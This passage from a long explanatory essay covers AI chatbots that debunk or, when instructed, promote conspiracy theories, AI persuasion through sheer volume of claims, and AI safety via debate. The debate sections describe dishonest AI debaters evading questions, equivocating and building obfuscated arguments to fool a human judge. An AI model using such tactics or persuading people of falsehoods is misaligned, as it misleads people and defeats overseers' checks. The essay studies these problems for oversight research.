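Someone who believed every item rated above the midpoint between the two averages would believe about 71% of the true items and 29% of the false ones. Believing an item would then multiply the odds that it was true by about 2.5, whereas being convinced multiplied the odds by only 1.125 for the imaginary reader of ancient history.

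The experiments may overstate how well people judge the truth of news, though. As in the headline survey by Stewart and colleagues, the question may have made people think about accuracy. Fact-checkers also tend to choose claims they can show to be false, and these may be easier to spot. Three of the papers used new headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them. In those, participants were worse at telling true from false and erred towards believing too much.

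Judging a headline also differs from judging a technical argument. A reader can compare a headline with everyday knowledge, and false news is often more sensational than true news. Neither clue helps much in deciding whether a particular pharaoh lived in the fifteenth century BC or the tenth. Unlike a headline, a technical argument may also come from a clever author who has spent years preparing answers to objections.

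Mercier and Alexander may both be right. Most people who saw the headline "Venus was once a comet" would probably reject it because it sounds absurd. Alexander got into trouble because he set that reaction aside and followed the argument. He suspects that less educated people are wiser in this respect, because they know a skilled talker could argue them into anything and so refuse to be convinced of anything that sounds weird.

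### The price of ignoring arguments

Such a rule protects whatever people already believe. Slate Star Codex notes that in some circles, "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird. In the example of the 10,000 theories, a reader who ignores all convincing arguments avoids 7,920 false theories but also misses 90 true ones.

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents move. He was right, but most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. A novice who trusted specialists would have been wrong about the continents in 1930, but twenty years later the same habit would have kept that novice from believing Velikovsky. To a novice the two men looked rather alike, since both worked outside their own profession and had collected a great deal of evidence that specialists dismissed.

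Alexander accepts this drawback for most people, but is glad that some still follow arguments wherever they lead. Such people are more likely to end up as terrorists or Velikovskians, in his view, but only they can discover that something basic is wrong. He admires doctors for their compromise of ignoring exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be mistaken, until other researchers have repeated and combined them. Doctors then adopt good ideas late instead of never, though some patients miss out on treatments that could have helped them in the meantime.

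Similarly, a novice can ask a specialist to look at a strange but convincing argument and withhold belief in the meantime. The specialist then has to do the work, and may already have many such requests. Like the maintainers of curl, the specialist cannot know in advance which ones are worth the time.

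## Chatbots that argue with conspiracy believers: refutation made cheap

A specialist doesn't have time to answer everyone who believes a strange theory, but an AI chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once. The same technology that people used to fill curl's inbox with false bug reports can also write refutations. Psychologists have tried it on believers in conspiracy theories, who have a reputation for ignoring evidence.

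### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into a short statement, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that the statement was true. People who rated their own theory below 50 did not continue.

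The model then received the participant's reasons and rating, and instructions to talk the participant out of the belief. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. They exchanged three rounds of messages with it, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group had a similar conversation about an unrelated topic, to show how far ratings would fall without counterarguments.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. About 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended up below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. The difference in the second experiment was 12.3 points. Even people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview moved by about 6 points. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

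These are the figures as first published, and they contain some errors. In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public data. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and belief still fell by about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who helped start the research on backfire effects, said he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments (Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

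The most surprising result is how long the effect lasted. Ordinary fact-checks in the 2020 election experiments lost about half their effect within a week. When Costello and colleagues contacted participants again after ten days and two months, their belief had not measurably recovered, and this result held in the corrected analysis. Perhaps people remember a rebuttal better when it answers reasons they have just written down, but the experiments did not test this.

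### What a chatbot changes

Most obviously, chatbots reduce the effort of writing a refutation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters at persuading people in text chats. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The models wrote 294 words in under a second, which would take a debater nearly nine minutes at the same pace, not counting any research.

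A chatbot can also draw on facts about almost any subject. Unlike the scientists who debated Duane Gish, it can answer a claim about the melting of steel and then one about the flag on the Moon, which had a rod along its top edge to hold it out.

A chatbot can also address the reasons a particular person gives. Two people may believe that the Moon landings were fake for different reasons, and a general article will spend much of its length on points that don't matter to one of them. A meta-analysis covering 28,000 people supports being specific. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, examining a theory's dates and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism. Offering another explanation of the events also seemed to help, as it did in the warehouse fire experiments when people were told about signs of arson.

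Finally, a chatbot can keep answering the same question without tiring, but a persistent user may still get it to accept a false claim. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes a report from UNESCO and University College London in which researchers kept disputing models' correct answers about the climate. All fifteen models eventually accepted something false. The researchers were testing how models respond to pressure, and a model instructed to debunk a theory might keep to its correct answers for longer.

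### Facts, friendliness or trust in machines

A chatbot is polite and patient, and some people may think it neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 conspiracy believers to find out which ones matter.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
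| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Model told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly worse than the original. The replies without evidence still contradicted the theory, but they relied on stories, analogies and appeals to sympathy for the people affected. The instruction removed specific facts, sources and precise reasoning together, so it's unclear which mattered most. The experiment could also detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the full effect, so friendliness might still help a little.

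A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 in the control group. After adjusting for starting beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimated that the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect, though the true share could be anywhere from 58% to 100%.

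People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with low trust still moved by about 11 points. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the chatbot worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that a person with the same facts could do about as well, although few people have them for every theory.

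### Other theories, and a possible failure to replicate

The method has also worked on beliefs tied to party loyalty. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. It reduced their confidence in those claims more than a plain statement that the claims were wrong did. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked as well as tailoring the information, but the chatbot checked the facts in both versions. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reported a lasting fall in antisemitic beliefs. Participants also came to view Jews more favourably, whereas most corrections do much less to change attitudes.

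Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories that are still emerging. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024.

The closest thing to a failed replication is a study described in an article reposted on the website Brewminate. It found that people's beliefs softened after they reflected on them, with or without a chatbot. The effect attributed to chatbots may therefore come from reflection. But control groups in the other experiments also wrote out their reasons, and their ratings hardly fell. In *Just the Facts*, some people rated their belief before explaining their evidence, so any softening from the explanation would have added to the measured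 fall. Their ratings fell by 10.3 points, about as much as everyone else's.

The Brewminate article also warns that the most worrying believers may be immune to persuasion. This warning is harder to dismiss, because few violent extremists are likely to fill in online surveys, and the other experiments provide little evidence about people who don't.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

Chatbots can also produce tailored arguments for false conclusions with little effort. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned each to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. Almost all the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief, on the same scale from 0 to 100.

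| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the truth had no clear advantage unless the model had to stick to it. GPT-4o's safeguards made almost no difference. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than those against it. A separate Penn State study may help explain this. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was "ridiculously wrong".

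GPT-5.2, however, usually argued against the theory even when instructed to support it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can therefore build a model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three companies' models mostly followed the instructions.

Limiting GPT-4o to accurate claims cut its effect by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. The remaining effect came largely from true but misleading facts. Bastiat had complained about such half-truths, and checking claims one by one won't catch them.

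The researchers then used a second chatbot conversation to rebut the false claims from the first. In the experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. That is encouraging, but people who had heard only the case against the theory ended up 12 points below their starting point. The correction also came immediately, from a source that admitted the deception. Outside an experiment, somebody would first have to find the people who had been misled.

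Debunking had a greater advantage when the researchers asked people to write a social media post about the theory. The proportion who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, and rose by at most 9 points after they heard the case for it. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe, although these were practice posts that nobody published.

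### Persuasion by number of claims

When AI argues about ordinary politics, a less unusual subject than conspiracy theories, facts also seem to matter most. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They gave the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or presenting a lot of information.

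The information strategy worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average. This casts some doubt on the idea that chatbots succeed by tailoring their arguments, but every model could still respond to what people wrote during the conversation.

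More claims also meant more mistakes. With the information strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other strategies, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. If we take 25 and 10 as the totals, the information strategy produced about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with about 8 and 2 for the other strategies.

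The errors were probably a side effect rather than the reason the models persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive.

The contest with the debaters tests the effect of volume more directly. The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its replies to their own past conversations, they were still 4.1 points behind. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the debaters.

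### How far this resembles a Gish gallop

At two minutes per answer, a person would need 74 minutes to refute 37 claims, but the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, enough to answer seven. Listeners didn't filter out the bad claims themselves either. In the debating experiments, people who heard a higher share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up.

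A Gish gallop, however, consists of weak arguments, and 81% of the claims in the 2025 study were accurate. Gish's opponents also had to respond within a debate's time limit, whereas someone using a chatbot can stop it, ask about one claim and look up the answer before continuing. The debunking didn't depend on sheer volume either, since halving the length of the replies in *Just the Facts* cut the number of claims per conversation from 26 to 18 without reducing the effect.

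The refuter can now work just as fast. The correction after the pro-conspiracy chats went through all the false claims, which no scientist on a stage with Gish could do. If both sides use AI, writing a refutation may take about as much effort as writing the false claim, but reading the arguments still takes a person as long as ever.

The effects of political persuasion also faded. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation may therefore influence people much less than whoever keeps talking to them afterward.

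### Who would talk to a debunking chatbot

The believers studied in *Just the Facts* signed up for a paid survey without knowing that it was about conspiracy theories. Outside a survey, a believer has to want to talk to the chatbot. If 2% of 1,000 believers agreed to a conversation, and 23% of those ended up below the midpoint, as in the second experiment, the chatbot would change the minds of about five people.

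The people who agree may also be the easiest to convince. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to check climate claims. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to find the information more credible.

The success of single messages suggests a way around this. People often post their reasons for believing a theory, and anyone could paste those reasons into a chatbot and post its reply. The believer would only have to read it. But participants in the experiment had agreed to take part, and believers may be much less receptive to an unrequested reply from a stranger.

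Many people ask AI to check claims, including X users who have asked Grok about tens of thousands of posts, but counting their questions doesn't show whether the answers changed their minds. In August 2026, NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots' answers by asking about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

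Full Fact (2026) got less reassuring results the same month, when it asked AI models about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Several repeated the misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction.

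## Debates over physics problems: errors nobody can find, and rules to deal with them

A professional fact-checker could check what the debunking chatbots told conspiracy believers. Checking is harder when an AI system answers a question that nobody available could have answered, such as whether a 500-page contract contains a loophole. This difficulty affects training as well as use, because developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system do the refuting.

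### A game for two AI systems

In the proposed debate, two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which said "the most useful true thing". Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which is nearly the opposite of Brandolini's law. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could settle whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

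In one of their examples, two systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer to that, Bali wins. Each side picks the reply it thinks is strongest, so the judge doesn't have to weigh everything that could be said about the two places.

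Two of the rules would have hurt Duane Gish. Under one, a debater who switches arguments loses, so the first system could not have answered the suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!" Under the other, the refuter needs to find a flaw in only one of the claimant's arguments, however many there are. Each extra weak argument therefore gives the refuter another target, whereas in Gish's debates it left him another unanswered claim. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence. For those, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack it only if they overstate their confidence.

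A short debate can settle a dispute over a long calculation, such as a count of prime numbers. Suppose a claimant says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The refuter asks for the count in each half, and the claimant says five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The refuter knows that there are only four up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7) and challenges the first count. The claimant splits it into three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The refuter challenges the second of these, and the judge has to check only the five numbers from 6 to 10, of which only 7 is prime. For a false count of the primes up to a billion, about 30 such rounds would narrow the dispute to a single number.

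In this example the refuter always knows which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues made the same assumption in their main theoretical result by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. A judge who can do only quick calculations can then get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. They called this result an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to achieve it. They also worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear or fail to follow an argument full of unfamiliar terms.

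### Icebergs and evasive debaters

AI systems could not yet hold such a debate, so people took their place. *Writeup* describes trials that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky puzzles. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after reading for at most ten minutes.

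Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or keep repeating the most persuasive part of their case. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest side didn't want to answer, so they asked what "the density varying" meant and added a question of their own. Judges struggled to remember which objections the debaters had dealt with.

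The researchers therefore structured the debates. Each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. They then debated one disputed claim in the same way, then one of the sub-claims behind it, and so on. Whoever won the last and narrowest dispute won the whole debate, so debaters no longer gained by changing the subject.

Being vague still worked for dishonest debaters. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, the tub would overflow if it displaced more water, but it doesn't. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which claim was under attack. The honest side had 250 characters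 to explain this to a judge who was already confused about displacement.

To deal with this, the researchers introduced cross-examination. A debater may question copies of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which don't know which claim is now in dispute. If the copies all say that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater can attack the step from displacement to overflowing. If they disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so when an answer was surprising, the debaters went back to the earlier point and replayed the debate from there.

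A later rule made exaggeration expensive. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge simply favours whoever was closer to the truth, the exaggerator wins 98 times out of 100. The researchers switched to a score based on logarithms:

exaggerator's points = ln(exaggerator's probability for what happened) − ln(honest debater's probability for what happened).

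The exaggerator now gains 0.02 points in each of the 98 debates and loses 5.3 points in each of the other two, for a net loss of about 8.6 points.

### An error that neither side can find

These rules help an honest debater who knows where the error is, but an honest debater may not know. Elizabeth Barnes, who led the trials with Paul Christiano, played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes reasoned that without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, or someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that water would squirt farther from one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not say which step was wrong.

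The point about perpetual motion alone might have persuaded a judge. But the researchers wanted one small claim to decide each debate, because a judge who has to weigh two large arguments is in the same position as the young reader of Velikovsky.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this was a general problem. A dishonest debater could often produce an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

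They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. It is the product of two primes that nobody has made public. Suppose the debate is about whether the number has any factors besides 1 and itself. An honest debater can prove that it does without finding them. For example, dividing 2^*p* by *p* leaves a remainder of 2 whenever *p* is an odd prime. Dividing 2^15, or 32,768, by 15 leaves 8, so we know that 15 is not prime without having to find 3 or 5. Better tests of this kind work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits.

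The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and that it has no factor above X. These claims cannot both be true, but an honest debater who could reliably say which was false, whatever X the opponent chose, could also factor the number. The smaller factor is below 2^1024, and each answer would halve the range, so 1,024 answers would be enough to find it. Since nobody is known to be able to factor RSA-2048, the honest debater can only say that at least one of the claims is wrong.

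The trouble is that the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. In both debates the judge sees a complicated argument, one side that vouches for it, and another side that insists there is an error somewhere but can't say where. Checking a few steps hardly helps. Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps, and the bad one has a single error. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will find no error in the good argument, and will find none in the bad one 98% of the time. If the judge started with even odds, then after 20 clean checks,

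probability that the argument is sound = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.98) ≈ 50.5%.

Reaching 90% would take about 890 checks. Until then, the outcome of the debate effectively depends on who has the burden of proof. If the judge accepts any argument in which the refuter can't find the error, the obfuscated argument wins, but if general suspicion is enough to defeat an argument, the honest proof loses too.

Refuting the dishonest argument takes vastly more work than making it only because the rules require the refuter to locate the error. The argument is two lines long, and locating its error means factoring a 617-digit number, but one quick test shows that its conclusion is false.

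Barnes and Christiano doubted that RSA-2048 itself would be a problem in a real debate, because the honest side could point out that finding an error in a short proof is much easier than factoring. If the opponent can't find an error, there probably isn't one. They saw no such difference in the physics arguments. An expert may distrust an approach because similar ones have failed before, but a judge can't check that experience step by step. Honest arguments also became long. In one example, a partial version already had around 30 parts, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a detail to favour the honest side.

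The evidence comes from a small group's own debates, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Still, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to the problem of hard-to-find errors among the things debate would need before it could help show that an advanced AI system is safe.

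### Writing out the whole argument

A reader of the 2020 report suggested making both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge understands, so that the honest side could read the other's argument and quote the faulty passage. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved what a rule like this can achieve. In the simplest version, the claimant writes out every step, the refuter points to one, and the judge checks only that step. The refuter wins if the step is wrong.

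The main example is an AI system that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Paying lawyers to read every draft during training would be far too expensive. In a debate, the refuter reads the whole draft, so a person has to read only the disputed passage.

The proof assumes that a person could judge each step and that the AI systems can predict the person's judgements. Under these assumptions, the honest side needs only slightly more computing than it takes to work through the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

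Judges may not need to read much. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out that a judge has to look at no more than 23 bits, or yes-or-no symbols, in a debate over a calculation with a million elementary operations. The refuter uses 20 bits to identify the operation that is wrong, and the other three are that operation's result and its two inputs. However, the debaters again have unlimited computing power, so the refuter never has trouble finding the error.

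Writing everything out is impractical when the argument is too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may have learned shortcuts that no person could check directly. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 shortcut steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full argument then has a million steps. The claimant could instead write out the 1,000 shortcut steps and explain only the one the refuter picks, which takes 2,000 steps in all. But the refuter may not know which shortcut step is wrong, and then the claimant can again get away with an obfuscated argument.

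### Betting on the sub-claims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask the refuter to find the error. Their claimant, the "prover", breaks a claim into sub-claims. The refuter, or "estimator", says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They continue in the same way with that sub-claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge. In the last round, a prover who has called the estimate too low receives

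prover's gain = 1 (if the sub-claim is true) or 0 (if it is false) − estimated probability.

Suppose a false claim rests on ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. Under the older rules, the refuter had to challenge one of the ten, so the prover would have won nine times out of ten.

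In earlier rounds, the prover can also gain by spotting that the estimator's probabilities for the sub-claims don't fit its probability for the whole claim. This is meant to catch an estimator that unfairly doubts a true claim, but it works only if the prover's argument is stable, meaning that slightly lower probabilities for the sub-claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 sub-claims all being true. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This rejects the whole claim, but the estimate for each sub-claim is only one percentage point too low, so the prover has almost nothing to gain by correcting it.

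Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a prover with a true claim can win if it knows the answer to every sub-claim and its argument is stable. If the claim is false, the estimator can keep the prover from gaining from it, even when the argument is unstable and nobody can find the error. The estimator needs only moderately more computing than the prover if the prover uses few sub-claims at a time. Each additional sub-claim used at once multiplies the bound on the estimator's work by about eight.

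The result for false claims holds on average over many questions, so the prover might still get away with some false answers. The estimator's best strategy also depends on the prover's, which could make the two hard to train together. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

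When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the method online in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes commented that the technical work was impressive but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

### Checking papers at random

Chen, Li and Xun then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler method, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The refuter uses a kind of lottery to choose which sub-claim to challenge, without estimating whether any of them is true.

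In their example, an AI system has carried out a social science study and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. The judge would accept this if most of the published papers on the subject supported the assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the system claims that 66 of them support it. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so the system is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A refuter who checks one of the 66 at random will find a false sub-claim at least one time in four.

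If the system cites 50 papers as support for the assumption, it may be wrong about only one of them, but the refuter has to check all 50 to be sure.

| Papers said to give support | False sub-claims if there is no majority | Chance that one random check finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | at least 1 | 2% |
| 55 | at least 6 | 11% |
| 66 | at least 17 | 26% |
| 99 | at least 50 | 51% |

Li and colleagues measure how fragile an argument is by a number they call its fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. For a majority vote,

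ρ = 1 ÷ chance that one random check finds a false sub-claim,

which is 50 in the first row and about 4 in the third. Where some sub-claims matter more than others, the refuter can calculate how often to pick each one to get the best guaranteed chance of finding an error.

Each sub-claim may need an argument of its own. Suppose there are three levels of argument, each with 99 sub-claims and a ρ of 4. The refuter picks a sub-claim at each level, and a person checks the last one. If the original claim is false, the chance of ending on a false sub-claim is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. One debate will probably miss the error, but 191 debates would have a 95% chance of finding it. Checking every sub-claim at the bottom level would take 99³ (970,299) checks, about 5,000 times as many.

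This works only if the claimant can't choose a more fragile argument. Otherwise, a liar would say that exactly 50 of the 99 papers gave support, and do the same at every level, which would reduce the refuter's chance to 1 in 125,000. So the debaters agree on a limit for ρ in advance, and the claimant loses immediately if the refuter shows that an argument exceeds it.

There is also good reason to distrust such arguments when people have to judge the evidence. Somebody who assesses 50 papers with 99% accuracy has only a 61% chance of getting all 50 right, if the mistakes are independent. Even an honest conclusion is therefore unreliable if it depends on every one of those judgements.

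Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, if the debaters repeat the debate enough times. Each side also does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does. The refuter needs to know only how the claimant combines sub-claims into a conclusion, not whether any of them is true. The claimant has the harder job because it must know the right answer to every sub-claim.

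They also proved that no other rules could do much better under the same conditions. If ρ is at least 4 at each of three levels, the errors in a false claim can be placed where any particular way of checking is unlikely to find them. Even if an honest refuter and the judge can see the whole argument and work together, *m* checks give them at most an *m* in 64 chance of telling such a claim from a true one. They need at least 58 checks to be right 95% of the time.

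This limit assumes that the debaters and the judge can draw on human judgement only by asking questions and getting answers. Better rules might use some knowledge of how people reach those answers, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could describe human judgement precisely enough. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the opponent, so one AI system has to convince the judge alone. Their method works if the conclusion would stay the same even if a small share of the judgements were wrong, or if the judgements follow a particular mathematical pattern.

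### True claims with fragile arguments

A claimant can also lose while telling the truth. Suppose that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, and the AI system reports this correctly. With a limit of 4 on ρ, it loses, because the refuter can't easily tell its argument from one with a single false sub-claim. The system could win with a single sturdier argument, perhaps based on a different kind of evidence, but it may not be able to find one.

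Under the same limit, a short argument can be fragile and still pass. For example, a claim may rest on four sub-claims that all have to be true, because checking four things is easy. Breaking a long argument into short ones doesn't solve the problem. If a proof with 1,000 essential steps is arranged in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, it has ten levels with a ρ of 2 at each. Finding an error by random picks would then take at least as many checks as reading the whole proof, since 2^10 is 1,024.

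Mathematical proofs generally have this form, because one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, and reserving debate for claims that depend on a body of imperfect evidence.

That still leaves long, fragile arguments that no program can check. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify in a debate. If they are right, an overseer who uses these rules will have to reject many correct answers to keep out false ones.

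## Whether debate helps the judge: experiments with people and AI models

Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to settle whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Most of these experiments measure how often a judge correctly answers questions with known answers.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. This resembles ordinary training by human feedback, where a person rates an AI system's answer without hearing the other side. The consultant typically argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant is right half the time. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael pointed out that the AI judge in one early study believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy easy for debate to beat.

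The early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people debates of one or two turns about long stories, and the judges became no more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let judges see only the passages of the story the debaters quoted, and these judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues got a similar result with AI debaters in 2024.

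Hiding the story from the judge gives debate an advantage, because the debaters supply evidence that the judge lacks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks in which the judge could see everything. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

### People who start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate helps judges who already have an opinion. The researchers picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as lab-grown embryo models, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over each pair, in three turns of up to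 100 words.

Participants first said whether they thought the development had happened, and about half were wrong. Someone who believes nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater on the false side of that question appealed to this belief by arguing, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

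The experiments involved 507 people in all, but the main comparison rests on 172 of them.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

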